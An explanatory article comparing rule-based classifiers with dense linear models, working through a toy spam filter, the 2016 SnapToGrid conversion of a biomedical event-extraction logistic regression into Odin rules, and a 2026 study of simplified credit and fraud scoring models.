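# Rule sets and dense linear models: how much accuracy is lost when features must be written as rules

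## Rule sets and linear models over many features

Rule sets and linear models are two kinds of classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A rule set does this with if-then statements that a person can read and check one at a time. A linear model does it by adding up a number for every property of the input that it takes into account, and in text classification there can be thousands or millions of these properties. Rules are easier to inspect and repair, but it is an open question how many more errors they make.

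### Features and weights

A feature is one measurable property of an input, such as whether an email contains the word "prize" or how old a loan applicant is. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe classification as extracting features from an input and then using them to pick a class. People can write the second step by hand, for example with the textbook's rule that a text is positive if it contains "love" without "don't" just before it. Supervised learning, in which an algorithm sets the classifier's parameters from examples that people have labelled, is more common.

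Logistic regression is the standard linear model for this job. It learns a weight wᵢ for each feature xᵢ, plus a constant b, the bias. For a new input it computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and converts the total into a probability:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The output is "yes" when the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above zero. Jurafsky and Martin's worked example classifies a film review using six features. The review has three positive words (weight 2.5), two negative words (weight −5.0), the word "no" (weight −1.2), three first- or second-person pronouns (weight 0.5), no exclamation mark (weight 2.0), and a length whose logarithm is 4.19 (weight 0.7). With a bias of 0.1, z is 0.833, so the probability that the review is positive is 0.70.

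Training looks for weights that give the correct labels a high probability. Without any brake it overfits: a word that happens to occur in only one class of the training examples gets a very large weight by accident. Regularisation is the brake. Training then maximises

Σ log P(y | x) − αR(w)

where R is a penalty on the weights and α sets its strength. In L2 regularisation R is the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks all of them and leaves many small ones. In L1 regularisation R is the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero, so that those features drop out of the model. Flach, in *Machine Learning*, puts the vocabulary of a typical Bayesian spam filter or text classifier at some 10,000 terms. An L2 model over such a vocabulary keeps a non-zero weight on nearly every word, and that makes it a dense feature-weight model.

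### Rules and how they combine

A rule is an if-then statement. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, define it as a list of tests paired with a label. The label applies only when every test holds.

The simplest way to combine the rules in a set is to classify an input as positive if at least one rule fires and negative otherwise, which makes the classifier an OR of ANDs. Vidal and Ferry (2026) take this arrangement as the standard one in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) measures the complexity of such a set by adding up the lengths of its rules. The drawback of the negative default is that inputs no rule covers get a decision without an explanation, as *Learning High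 Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) points out.

An ordered rule list is an "if, else if, else" chain in which the first condition that holds determines the class. The order makes exceptions easy to write. In a spam filter, for example, the first rule can accept all mail from a known colleague before any later rule tests for the word "prize".

In a weighted rule set, each rule that fires adds a number to a total. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the open-source mail filter adds the scores of all the rules that apply to an email and declares it spam if the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default. Flach once lost an important email because SpamAssassin marked it as spam. The email concerned a conference with the web domain ecmlpkdd2008.org, which has eleven non-vowels in a row. Two rules about vowel-free names fired, and their scores of 2.5 and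 3.1 were enough to pass the threshold.

A weighted rule set in which every rule contains just one test is a linear model over yes/no features. Flach presents SpamAssassin as such a model.

How closely a rule set can match a linear model depends on the rule language, which determines the conditions a rule may contain. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh and Le Bodic, 2025) describes the usual language for numeric data as conjunctions of thresholds on single variables, such as "age is at least 65". The paper uses a broader language, in which a test can compare a weighted sum of a few variables with a threshold. A feature is convertible if the chosen language can express its test, so whether it is convertible depends on the language.

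### One spam filter, written twice

Here is a small filter as an unordered rule set:

- IF the message contains "free" AND "prize" THEN spam.
- IF the message contains "click" AND "account" THEN spam.

Any other message is classified as not spam. The table below shows a logistic regression for the same task. It uses six words as features, each set to 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The two right-hand columns apply the model to two short messages. Message A reads "Click here for your free sample." Message B reads "Thanks for coming to the meeting. The prize draw is free to enter."

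| | Weight | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| prize | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| click | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| account | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| meeting | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| thanks | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| bias | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Total z | | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Probability of spam | | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Output of the weighted sum | | spam | not spam |
| Output of the two rules | | not spam | spam |

The two filters give the same result when a message contains only "free" and "prize" out of the six words, or only "click" and "account". They give different results for both messages in the table. Message A contains half of each rule, so it satisfies neither, but the weights of its two words add up to enough for the linear model to flag it. Message B satisfies the first rule, so the rule set flags it. The linear model does not, because "meeting" and "thanks" are evidence of ordinary office mail and lower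 the score, while the rule set has no way to include evidence against spam.

Someone could patch the rules by adding one for "free" and "click" and attaching "and not 'meeting'" to others. Matching the six-word weighted sum on every possible message this way takes eleven rules of three or four conditions each, which raises the total rule length from 4 conditions to 41.

A linear model can sometimes be rewritten as rules without losing accuracy. Flach gives the example of a small spam filter with two tests, each with a weight of 4, and a threshold of 5. The total exceeds 5 only when both tests succeed, so the single rule "IF both tests succeed THEN spam" classifies every email the same way.

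### Four restrictions

"Turning a model into rules" can impose four different restrictions, and a single conversion may impose all of them at once.

Writing a model as rules limits which features it can use. If the rule language can only test for words, it cannot express the logarithm of a review's length, so the model loses that feature, however large its weight. Features learned by a neural network are a harder case, because often nobody can say in words what they measure. Guidotti and colleagues make an understandable feature space a main requirement for any interpretable model. By that standard, a rule that uses a feature nobody can describe helps its reader little.

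Limiting how many features a model uses is separate from requiring it to be written as rules. L1 regularisation lowers the number of features indirectly. Vidal and Ferry survey methods that explicitly cap the number of non-zero weights, which turns training into a search over subsets of features, of which there are 2ᵖ for p features (64 for six). The result can still be an ordinary linear model with fractional weights, so a researcher can measure how much accuracy is lost to a cap without writing any rules.

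Rules also tend to replace numeric values with yes/no tests. In the film review, replacing the three word counts with "at least one" or "none" while keeping the same weights lowers the total from 0.833 to −0.167, which changes the classification from positive to negative. This somewhat overstates the damage, since in practice one would retrain the weights and could use several thresholds for each count. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that chooses the thresholds and weights together.

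The last difference is the precision of the weights. Scoring systems, which are common in medicine and credit, use small whole-number weights that a person can add up with little or no help from a computer. Using such coarse weights should often not reduce accuracy. In Flach's two-test filter, for example, any weight between 2.5 and 5 on both tests gives the same four answers. A rule set in which any firing rule decides the class is the extreme case, because single words have no weight of their own and each complete rule has one all-or-nothing weight.

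Each of these restrictions explains one of the two disagreements in the spam example. Without "meeting" and "thanks", the logistic regression also labels message B spam, so the rules' error there comes from using fewer features. With the remaining four words, the regression still labels message A spam while the rules miss it, so that error comes from the all-or-nothing weights.

### Measuring the cost

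An accuracy loss is the fall in held-out performance that a stated restriction causes. Held-out performance is measured on examples not used in training, because a model that has memorised its training examples will score very well on them. When labelled data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

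Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, misleads when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate and finds nothing. Precision and recall expose it. Precision is the share of flagged items that truly belong to the class, recall is the share of the class that the classifier flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

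F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier cannot make up for terrible recall with perfect precision.

The measured loss depends on the metric. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 messages, 100 of them spam. The two rules flag 50 messages, 45 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.45 and an F1 of 0.60. The weighted sum flags 100, 80 of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.80. The rules score 20 points lower than the weighted sum in F1 but two points lower in accuracy (94% against 96%).

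The baseline matters just as much. If a logistic regression over only the four words in the rules reaches an F1 of 0.65, then 15 of the 20 points are lost because of the missing words and five because of the rule format. If the rules were instead compared with a badly regularised linear model with an F1 of 0.62, they would appear to lose only two points. A figure for the accuracy lost by using rules is meaningless without the name of the model they were compared with, the features that model had, and how carefully it was tuned.

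Small gaps may also be due to chance. A common check is the paired bootstrap, which builds thousands of new test sets by sampling examples from the original with replacement. It then counts how often the better system's lead is at least twice the original lead. The threshold is doubled because the lead in the new sets averages about the original lead, not zero. If the lead is that large in 47 of 10,000 sets, the p-value is 0.0047, so chance alone would rarely produce the original lead.

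### Rules that decide and rules that explain

People also use rules to explain a model that stays in place. Vidal and Ferry draw the line between models that are transparent by design and explanations that someone generates afterwards for a model too complex to read. (A linear model can fall on either side. They count regression models as comprehensible only while the number of parameters is limited, and whether anyone can read one with thousands of weights is a dispute of its own.)

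Rules that only explain a model are judged by their fidelity, which is how closely they reproduce the model's outputs, right or wrong. They can mislead, but they don't reduce accuracy, because the original model still makes the predictions. When rules do the classifying themselves, they can lose accuracy, and fidelity is a poor substitute for a test against true labels, because rules that agree with a model on 95% of inputs may be more or less accurate than it on the other 5%.

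A rule set extracted from another model should be judged by its own errors, because it replaces that model. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) selects between 5 and 30 rules from a fitted ensemble, a large collection of decision trees that predict jointly. On four public datasets, these small sets consistently outperformed compact tree models that other methods had built directly. The same standard applies to rules derived from a fitted linear model, as in a 2016 experiment on biomedical text.

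## Converting a biomedical text classifier into rules

In *SnapToGrid*, Valenzuela-Escárcega, Hahn-Powell and colleagues (2016) converted a logistic regression with more than a million features into rules, scoring the result after each step. The F1 score fell from 40.30 to 32.57 (out of 100) during the conversion, then rose to 34.84 after two people edited the rules for an hour. The researchers wanted a program that experts could correct by hand. Machine-learned systems were winning the competitions in their field, but most large software vendors still worked mainly with rules, according to a 2013 survey they cite.

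### The task

The data come from BioNLP 2009, a public competition to find events involving proteins in the abstracts of biomedical papers. *Biomedical Event Extraction Using Convolutional Neural Networks and Dependency Parsing* (Björne and Salakoski, 2018) illustrates such events with the sentence "STAT3 phosphorylation may involve Vav and Rac-1." The program receives the sentence and the positions of its three proteins, STAT3, Vav and Rac-1. It has to find each event's trigger, the word that expresses the event, and then identify the event's participants and their roles.

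Here "phosphorylation" is the trigger of a phosphorylation event, in which a protein gains a phosphate group. STAT3 is the theme, the thing affected. The word "involve" is the trigger of two regulation events, which have the phosphorylation as their theme and Vav and Rac-1 as their causes.

*Overview of BioNLP’09 Shared Task on Event Extraction* (Kim, Ohta and colleagues, 2009) lists nine event types. Five of them, such as phosphorylation and gene expression, need only one protein as theme. Binding can have several themes. The other three are kinds of regulation, and these are the hardest, because a regulation event can have another event as its theme or cause. Under strict scoring, a predicted event is correct only if its type, its trigger and all its participants match the human annotation (looser variants allow, for example, a trigger that is off by one word). A program that misses "phosphorylation"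 in the example therefore loses that event and both regulation events. The best of the 24 competing teams reached an F1 of 51.95.

### Two classifiers and a million features

The Arizona system used two logistic regressions in sequence. With more than two labels, logistic regression has a separate set of weights for each label, computes a total for each, and picks the label with the highest total. The trigger classifier gave each word one of the nine event types or the label Nil, for "no event". The participant classifier then paired every trigger with every protein and every other trigger in the sentence, and labelled each pair theme, cause or Nil. The STAT3 sentence has two triggers and three proteins, which makes eight pairs. Four of them should be labelled theme or cause, and the other four Nil.

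Many of the features depend on grammar. A parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, links grammatically related words to form a network called a dependency graph. In the STAT3 sentence, it links the verb "involve" to its subject "phosphorylation" and its object "Vav".

The trigger classifier's features covered:

- the word itself, its dictionary form, whether it was on a list of triggers from the training data, and the words up to one and up to four places away;
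- bags of words for those windows and for the whole sentence, which record the words that occur but not their order;
- the grammatical links attached to the word, with and without the word at the other end;
- the number of proteins nearby and in the whole sentence.

The participant classifier used the shortest path through the dependency graph between the two members of a pair, with and without the words along the path, as features. It also used their order, their distance apart, their parts of speech, the number of proteins and triggers between them, and their neighbours in the graph. Other features combined the two members' labels, such as "regulation, phosphorylation" and the more general "regulation, event", to capture the fact that regulation events often have other events as themes.

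Trained with L2 regularisation on all of this, the model had 1,190,029 features with non-zero weights.

### From features to rules

The target language was Odin, which the same group had built for extracting information from text. *Description of the Odin Event Extraction Framework and Rule Language* (Valenzuela-Escárcega, Hahn-Powell and Surdeanu, 2015) defines two kinds of rule. One matches a sequence of words, and the other follows a path through the dependency graph.

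Many features translate directly. One feature of the participant classifier is true when a phosphorylation trigger has a protein as its passive subject, as in "MEK is phosphorylated". The corresponding rule is "IF the trigger is a phosphorylation trigger AND its passive subject is a protein THEN that protein is the theme". In Odin the main part takes one line:

`theme:Protein = >nsubjpass`

The `>` sign means "follow a link outwards from the trigger", and `nsubjpass` is the parser's name for the link to a passive subject.

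A feature has no conclusion of its own, since the weights in the logistic regression determine which label it supports. The converter therefore paired each condition with every possible conclusion, which meant theme or cause for each type of event. Many of these combinations make no sense. For example, a protein that is the passive subject of "phosphorylated" will hardly ever be the cause of a regulation event. The group relied on the weights to separate the sensible combinations from the others.

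The group could not convert every feature into a rule. As of June 2016, they write, an Odin rule had to describe a path with a fixed point at both ends, such as a trigger and a protein. This excluded bags of words, which record only that a word occurs somewhere in the sentence. It also excluded counts, such as the number of proteins in the sentence, and grammatical links that start at a possible trigger but don't lead to anything the program has already identified. The group removed all of these features and retrained the logistic regression on the rest.

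The remaining features were still far too many to read, so they replaced L2 regularisation with L1. The 10,926 features that had non-zero weights after this change became the rules.

### From weights to votes

Early on, Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues tried the simplest final step, which was to keep only the most likely label for each rule and discard the weights. They report that this worked poorly, though they give no score. They attribute the problem to ambiguous words. "Recruits", for instance, can indicate a binding event or a localization event, and the weights reflect how much evidence the training data contain for each.

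So they kept the weights but rounded them to whole numbers of votes. They made a histogram of all the weights and gave each bar a number of votes according to its position, counting outwards from zero. Weights in the second bar to the left of zero, for example, get two negative votes. To set the width of the bars they used a formula that the statistician David Scott published in 1979:

h = 3.5 σ n^(−1/3)

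Here h is the width, σ the standard deviation of the weights, and n their number. For 8,000 weights with a standard deviation of 0.4, the cube root of n is 20, so h = 3.5 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.07. The paper does not specify where the bars begin, but its description fits a boundary at zero. On that assumption, a weight between 0 and 0.07 becomes one vote, a weight between 0.07 and 0.14 becomes two, and a weight of −0.10 becomes minus two.

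Rounding of this kind can reverse a decision. In the invented example below, three rules fire on the same word.

| | Weight for phosphorylation | Votes | Weight for Nil | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.06 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Rule B | 0.06 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Rule C | 0.06 | 1 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Total | 0.18 | 3 | 0.10 | 4 |

Nil gets more votes even though the weights favour phosphorylation, so the program misses the event. This result depends on the position of the bars. If one bar were centred on zero, the two weights of 0.01 would get no votes, and phosphorylation would win by three to one.

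The finished system is a rule set with whole-number weights, so it is still a weighted sum. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy is lost by limiting the features to those Odin could express, limiting their number, and rounding the weights. It doesn't show how much is lost by letting a single rule decide the class. The only evidence on that is the early attempt without weights, which has no published score.

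### What each step cost

| Stage | Features or rules | Precision | Recall | F1 | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (L2), all features | 1,190,029 | 47.29 | 35.10 | 40.30 | |
| Logistic regression (L2), convertible features only | not reported | 56.22 | 26.77 | 36.27 | −4.03 |
| Logistic regression (L1), convertible features only | 10,926 | 59.35 | 25.54 | 35.72 | −0.55 |
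| Rules with votes | 10,926 | 62.98 | 21.97 | 32.57 | −3.15 |
| Rules after one hour of editing | 8,868 | 51.71 | 26.27 | 34.84 | +2.27 |

Before any editing, the conversion lost 7.73 points. Slightly more than half of that came from removing features, and most of the rest came from rounding the weights. L1 selection was nearly free. (The fall from over a million features to 10,926 overstates what L1 did, because some of those features had already gone in the step before.)

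The edited rules trail the L1 model by 0.88 points and the logistic regression with all its features by 5.46 points. The paper's abstract calls the penalty small and the rules similar in performance to the model they started from, which is true if the starting point is the L1 model.

Recall fell and precision rose at each of the three conversion steps. The group measured these scores on a development set of 1,809 events, so we can estimate how many events each version proposed. The full logistic regression proposed about 1,340, of which some 635 were right. The rules with votes proposed about 630, of which just under 400 were right. The converted system mostly fails by missing events, and a larger share of its proposals is correct than before.

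Some of this loss may come from a bias toward Nil rather than from the use of rules. The rules default to Nil when the evidence for an event is weak, and each step of the conversion weakened that evidence. Lowering the total for Nil by a fixed amount would have made the rules propose more events, raising recall but losing some precision. With precision at 63 and recall at 22, that could well have raised F1. The group did not try this kind of tuning at any stage.

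The grid is quite fine, so the loss from rounding is larger than one might expect. In the example with 8,000 weights, a weight one standard deviation above zero gets six votes. Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues attribute the loss to rare cases. Many specific triggers have few examples in the training data, so the weights connecting them to their event types are small. After rounding, these weights can no longer outvote Nil. Scott's formula doesn't protect them because it is designed to draw a good histogram. The group suggests histogram bars of unequal width as an improvement.

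They also trained both versions on smaller amounts of data. They say the rules trail the L1 model by one or two points throughout, but the gap in their tables is 3.15 points.

All of these figures come from one dataset. They were measured on its development set of 150 abstracts because the official scoring site for the test set was down. The paper has no significance tests. The L1 step removed only about 22 correct events and about 60 wrong ones, so its half-point loss could easily be due to chance. The losses of three and four points are less likely to be due to chance, but a second dataset could still give quite different values.

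The baseline was also modest. The system followed the design of the 2009 winner, but its F1 of 40.30 would have placed it around sixth in the competition, more than 11 points behind that winner. This comparison is rough because the competition used the test set. The group acknowledge that more features and tuning would have improved the system. A stronger logistic regression might have lost either more or less F1 in the conversion.

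### An hour of editing

Two doctoral students in linguistics then tried to improve the rules. They knew Odin and had a general idea of the task, but had one hour and no access to the data. The researchers call this setting artificial, and chose it so that any improvement had to come from reading the rules.

The students could not read all 10,926 rules in an hour, so they looked at random samples for recurring mistakes and recommended changes to whole families of rules. Many rules mentioned a specific protein, such as one that required MEK after "phosphorylates", and the students changed these to accept any protein. They added an optional step to the end of many grammatical paths, so that a rule for "phosphorylation of MEK" would also match "phosphorylation of the MEK protein". Parsers often mislabel the "by" phrase in a passive sentence, so the students made the rules accept the wrong label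 too. They also merged near-duplicates and deleted rules that were too vague to help, such as one that matched any noun, verb or adjective after a form of "be".

The changes recovered 2.27 of the 3.15 points lost to rounding, and F1 rose for eight of the nine event types. The improvement came entirely from recall. By the same estimate as before, the edited rules proposed about 290 more events than the unedited ones, of which fewer than 80 were correct. The trade-off was clearest for Binding, where recall rose from 12.90 to 22.18 while precision fell from 33.33 to 23.50. The group blame the students' limited knowledge of the task and the lack of data to test against, which seems reasonable. Anyone able to run the rules on a few hundred labelled sentences would have noticed the false positives.

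The trial is good evidence that people can find systematic faults in a converted model by reading parts of it. It is weaker evidence that edited rules can match a linear model, because nobody edited the linear model's features in the same way. For example, replacing the names of specific proteins with the word "protein" before training a logistic regression might have raised its score too.

### Was the rule language to blame?

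The four-point loss measures what one converter could write in Odin as of June 2016. It doesn't measure a limit on rules in general, because "the sentence contains the word 'binds'" is about as simple as a rule's condition can be. Spam rules that test for "free" and "prize" use only conditions of this kind. Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than this evidence supports, that rule languages must be extended to represent as much as feature-based models can.

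*Odin's Runes* (Valenzuela-Escárcega, Hahn-Powell and Surdeanu), published the same year, describes Odin's grammar, which appears to allow much of what the converter left out. Those omissions may therefore not be due to limits in Odin itself.

Bag-of-words features can be written in Odin because a rule about one word can set conditions on the words around it. The condition `(?= []* binds)` requires "binds" to appear somewhere later in the sentence, since `[]` stands for any word and `*` for any number of them. The condition `(?<= binds []*)` looks for "binds" earlier in the sentence. The 2015 manual allowed such backward searches only over a fixed distance, but *Odin's Runes* describes them as unrestricted in length. A rule that joins the two conditions with "or" is true if "binds" appears anywhere else in the sentence.

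Counts need more rules, but the same grammar can express them. A condition can require at least two proteins later in the sentence by matching a protein, then any words, then another protein. If the logistic regression adds 0.3 for every protein, we can write three rules worth 0.3 each, for at least one, at least two and at least three proteins. Together they add the same amount for any sentence with up to three proteins.

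Rules could also make at least partial use of grammatical links in which only one of the two words is specified. In their manual, Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues give a rule for finding marriages that ignores "marry" when a negation is attached to it. This rule tests for a link from the trigger without following it to another word. One of the patterns that the students simplified tests whether a noun is the subject of another word, so some features of this kind evidently survived the conversion. But a rule about a single word apparently couldn't check which word was at the other end of the link.

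The group may have left these features out because a pattern that the grammar permits may still run slowly or fail in the software. Readability is also a problem. A bag of words would add a rule for each of a great many words, such as one that adds a vote for binding whenever "cells" occurs. Each rule would be easy to understand, but a biologist would have little basis for saying whether it was right. The call to extend rule languages is plausible if it means that they need a shorter way to write such conditions, but the experiment doesn't show that rules can't express them.

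The experiment also doesn't show which of the missing features mattered, because the group removed the bags of words, the loose-ended links and the counts all at once. Three more training runs, each restoring one kind of feature, could have shown that one kind caused nearly all of the loss. Without the features, F1 fell by 4.07 points for the three regulation types together, compared with 2.14 for the other six types together. This may be because regulation triggers are often ordinary words like "involve", which indicate an event only in some sentences, so identifying the event depends more on the rest of the sentence.

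A result from the 2009 competition is another reason for doubt. The third-place team, which Kim and colleagues list as ConcordU, found event triggers with a dictionary and statistics, then used rules to find the events' participants. Its F1 of 44.62 on the test set was higher than any version of the Arizona system reached on the development set.

### Scores since 2016

The best systems already scored well above this logistic regression at the time of the experiment. Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues mention that more complex methods had scored up to 58 on the 2009 task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) reported 59.94 in *A multiple distributed representation method based on neural network*, and a year later Björne and Salakoski reached 57.84 with a different neural network.

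Researchers then turned mostly to later versions of the data. The 2011 version kept all the abstracts from 2009 and added some full papers, according to *Child-Sum EATree-LSTMs*. On that version, *Conditional Probability Joint Extraction of Nested Biomedical Events* lists a score of 63.96 for DeepEventMine, a system based on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Researchers still use the 2009 data for the first half of the task, finding triggers, and *Effective type label-based synergistic representation learning for biomedical event trigger detection* (Hao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports a new best result on it.

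*An evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025) tested several open general-purpose language models on the 2013 version of the data, and the best had an F1 of 33.48. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the ones now in use may do far better.

SnapToGrid can't convert any of these neural networks into rules, because it translates feature definitions, such as "the passive subject is a protein", into conditions, and the features these networks learn have no such definitions.

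## Which simplifications cost accuracy and which are nearly free

The biomedical conversion applied its restrictions one after another, so the accuracy lost at each step depended on the earlier steps. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, separated the losses better. They fitted a small model to each of four financial datasets and derived simpler versions that leave out different kinds of information. Dropping most of the features barely reduced accuracy. Replacing the weights with their signs reduced it slightly on two datasets and substantially on one. Replacing numeric features with yes/no tests reduced it by far the most, which seems to contradict an earlier study in which such tests, with small whole-number weights, matched full logistic regression.

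### A model that multiplies its features

The starting model is a monomial, a product of features raised to powers:

z = α · x₁^β₁ · x₂^β₂ · … · xₙ^βₙ

It is the simplest form of a method called *ECSEL* (2026), and it converts z into a probability with the same formula as logistic regression. For positive α, taking logarithms gives

log z = log α + β₁ log x₁ + β₂ log x₂ + … + βₙ log xₙ

so the monomial ranks people exactly as a linear model over the logarithms of the features would, with the exponents as weights.

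Lumadjeng and colleagues give a small example for credit-card default, with exponents of +1.4 for utilisation (the share of the credit limit a person uses), −0.9 for months employed and −0.4 for age. Doubling utilisation multiplies z by 2^1.4, or about 2.6, and doubling months employed multiplies it by about 0.54.

They derived four simpler versions from each fitted monomial:

- The pruned monomial keeps only the features with the largest exponents, in either direction.
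- The directional rule keeps those features and their exact values, but replaces every exponent with +1 or −1.
- The scorecard replaces each value with a yes/no condition, such as "utilisation is at or above the median", and gives each condition one to five points in proportion to its exponent.
- The tally uses the same conditions at one point each, which makes it an M-of-N rule.

In the example, the scorecard gives 5 points for high utilisation, 3 for short employment and 1 for low age. Its threshold is 6 points, while the tally's is two conditions. Both flag an applicant with high utilisation and short employment who isn't young, because that applicant gets 8 points and meets two conditions. Only the tally flags a young, recently hired applicant with low utilisation, who meets two conditions but gets only 4 points.

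### What each version scored

Defaults and frauds are rare, so the study measures performance by PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Suppose a model sorts ten applicants by risk, and the two who later default rank first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first defaulter and 2/4 at the second. PR-AUC is roughly the average of these, 0.75. A random order scores about the base rate, which is the share of positives in the data.

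| Dataset | Features | Base rate | Full | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan (default) | 42 | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Fraudecom (account fraud) | 6 | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Default (credit default) | 26 | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Creditcard (card fraud) | 30 | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

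The loss from pruning is tiny partly because Lumadjeng and colleagues kept the smallest number of features whose PR-AUC on separate validation data stayed within 0.01 of the full model's. The more informative result is that this took only about seven of 42 features on Loan and three of 30 on Creditcard. They also tried limiting the number of features during training, which selected the same features on three datasets and nearly the same ones on Default, with slightly higher PR-AUC on all four.

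Replacing exponents with their signs reduced accuracy the most on Loan. In one fitted Loan model, the exponent is 1.92 for total interest received and 0.22 for income. The replacement turns both into 1, so income counts as much as interest.

The same model's exponents may explain why yes/no tests did even worse there. The two largest are 1.92 for interest received and −1.77 for total payments. Because they are close in size and opposite in sign, the score depends mostly on the ratio of interest to payments, which is high for borrowers who have paid off little of the principal. Separate median tests on interest and on payments lose this ratio. A single test on the ratio would probably have kept much of the signal.

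Nobody refitted the scorecard's points after the values became yes/no conditions, so they still come from exponents that suited exact values. On Default, the tally, which gives every condition equal points, beat the scorecard, so the unequal points apparently hurt accuracy there.

All these losses are measured against the monomial, not a tuned logistic regression. In *ECSEL*, the general method, which can add several monomials together, was 97.62% accurate on a dataset of seeds, compared with 92.86% for logistic regression. Those percentages are consistent with a test set of 42 seeds, in which case the general method would have classified two more seeds correctly.

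### Why fidelity and accuracy come apart

On Default, the directional rule matched the full model's PR-AUC but ranked people quite differently. Lumadjeng and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure this fidelity to the full model's ranking. Tau is the share of pairs of people that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders (a variant, tau-b, corrects for ties). Identical rankings score 1, and the directional rule scored 0.744.

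The order of most of those pairs doesn't affect accuracy. On Default, where the base rate is 22%, about two thirds of the pairs are two people with the same outcome. Swapping two people who both repaid lowers fidelity but leaves accuracy unchanged. Swapping a defaulter with someone who repaid can either correct one of the model's mistakes or add one. On Creditcard, only about one pair in 300 contains a fraud and a genuine payment, so tau is almost useless for judging how well a version catches fraud. Pruning lowered tau to 0.698 there and reduced PR-AUC by 0.002.

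The study also recalibrated every version's scores into probabilities and found the probabilities reliable on all four datasets. Calibration is a weak test when positives are rare, because a model that gave every card payment the same 0.17% fraud probability would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish fraud from legitimate payments. The Creditcard tally has a calibration error of 0.000, but its PR-AUC is barely above the base rate.

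Anyone with the fitted exponents and the training data can predict the directional rule's fidelity before building it. The correlation between the two versions' log-scores is

ρ = βᵀΣd / (√(βᵀΣβ) · √(dᵀΣd))

where β holds the exponents, d holds their signs (with 0 for dropped features), and Σ is the covariance matrix of the logged features, which records how much each varies and how they vary together. A second formula converts the correlation into Kendall's tau:

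τ = (2/π) · arcsin ρ

If a model has weights of 3 and 1 on two uncorrelated features with a variance of one, and both weights are replaced with 1, then βᵀΣd is 3 + 1 = 4 and the square roots are √10 and √2. This gives ρ = 4/√20 = 0.894 and τ of about 0.70, so the two models put roughly 85% of pairs in the same order. With original weights of 10 and 1, τ falls to 0.56. With weights of 3 and 1 but a correlation of 0.8 between the features, τ rises to 0.89, because the division of weight matters less when features rise and fall together.

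The formula for ρ always holds, but the conversion to tau assumes that the logged features follow a normal distribution or a similarly shaped one. Across fifteen models on Loan, Default and Creditcard, the predicted tau differed from the observed value by 0.017 on average and by at most 0.039. On Fraudecom the average difference was 0.236. In one run there, a correlation of 0.973 implied a tau of 0.85, but the observed tau was 0.440. The main features in Fraudecom are small counts, such as how many accounts share an internet address, which produce many ties between accounts, and the conversion ignores ties.

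Lumadjeng and colleagues attribute the small loss in PR-AUC on Fraudecom to two features that dominate the rest. But their formula implies that flattening is more harmful when weights are unequal, so the small loss still lacks a good explanation.

### Which version readers preferred

The group showed the four simplified versions for Loan and Fraudecom to 36 people, without any performance figures. For every version, at least 92% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Participants rated the directional rule, the scorecard and the tally as easier to understand than the pruned monomial.

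The 14 respondents who worked in finance or risk said they would use the directional rule in 57% of cases and the scorecard or tally in 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% of cases and the scorecard or tally in 72%. These figures exclude two people with neither background. The samples are small, and nobody had to make a decision with the rules.

A bigger problem with the directional rule's popularity is that readers saw a verbal description of the classifier that scored 0.642, a linear model with weights of +1 and −1. The description predicts default when interest received is high, total payment is low, and so on. The classifier multiplies and divides exact values and compares the result with a threshold. The description includes neither the threshold nor a definition of "high", so a loan officer couldn't apply it to a case. Of the versions that readers found easier,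 only the scorecard and the tally could be worked out by hand, given the medians, and those lost the most accuracy.

### Five features and small whole numbers

The contrary evidence is older. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, proposed a recipe that they call select-regress-and-round. It selects a few features, adding at each step the one that most improves the fit, and then trains an L1-regularised logistic regression on them. Finally it rescales and rounds the weights:

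w = round(M × β / largest |β|)

With M = 3 and a largest weight of 1.56, weights of 0.92, 0.30 and 0.10 become 2, 1 and 0.

They tested the recipe on 22 public datasets, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative. (For the ten applicants above, it is 14/16, or 0.875.) Rules with five features and weights from −3 to 3 averaged 0.87, about the same as logistic regression on all the features (38 on average). Rounding alone lowered AUC by less than 0.01. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best, at 0.92.

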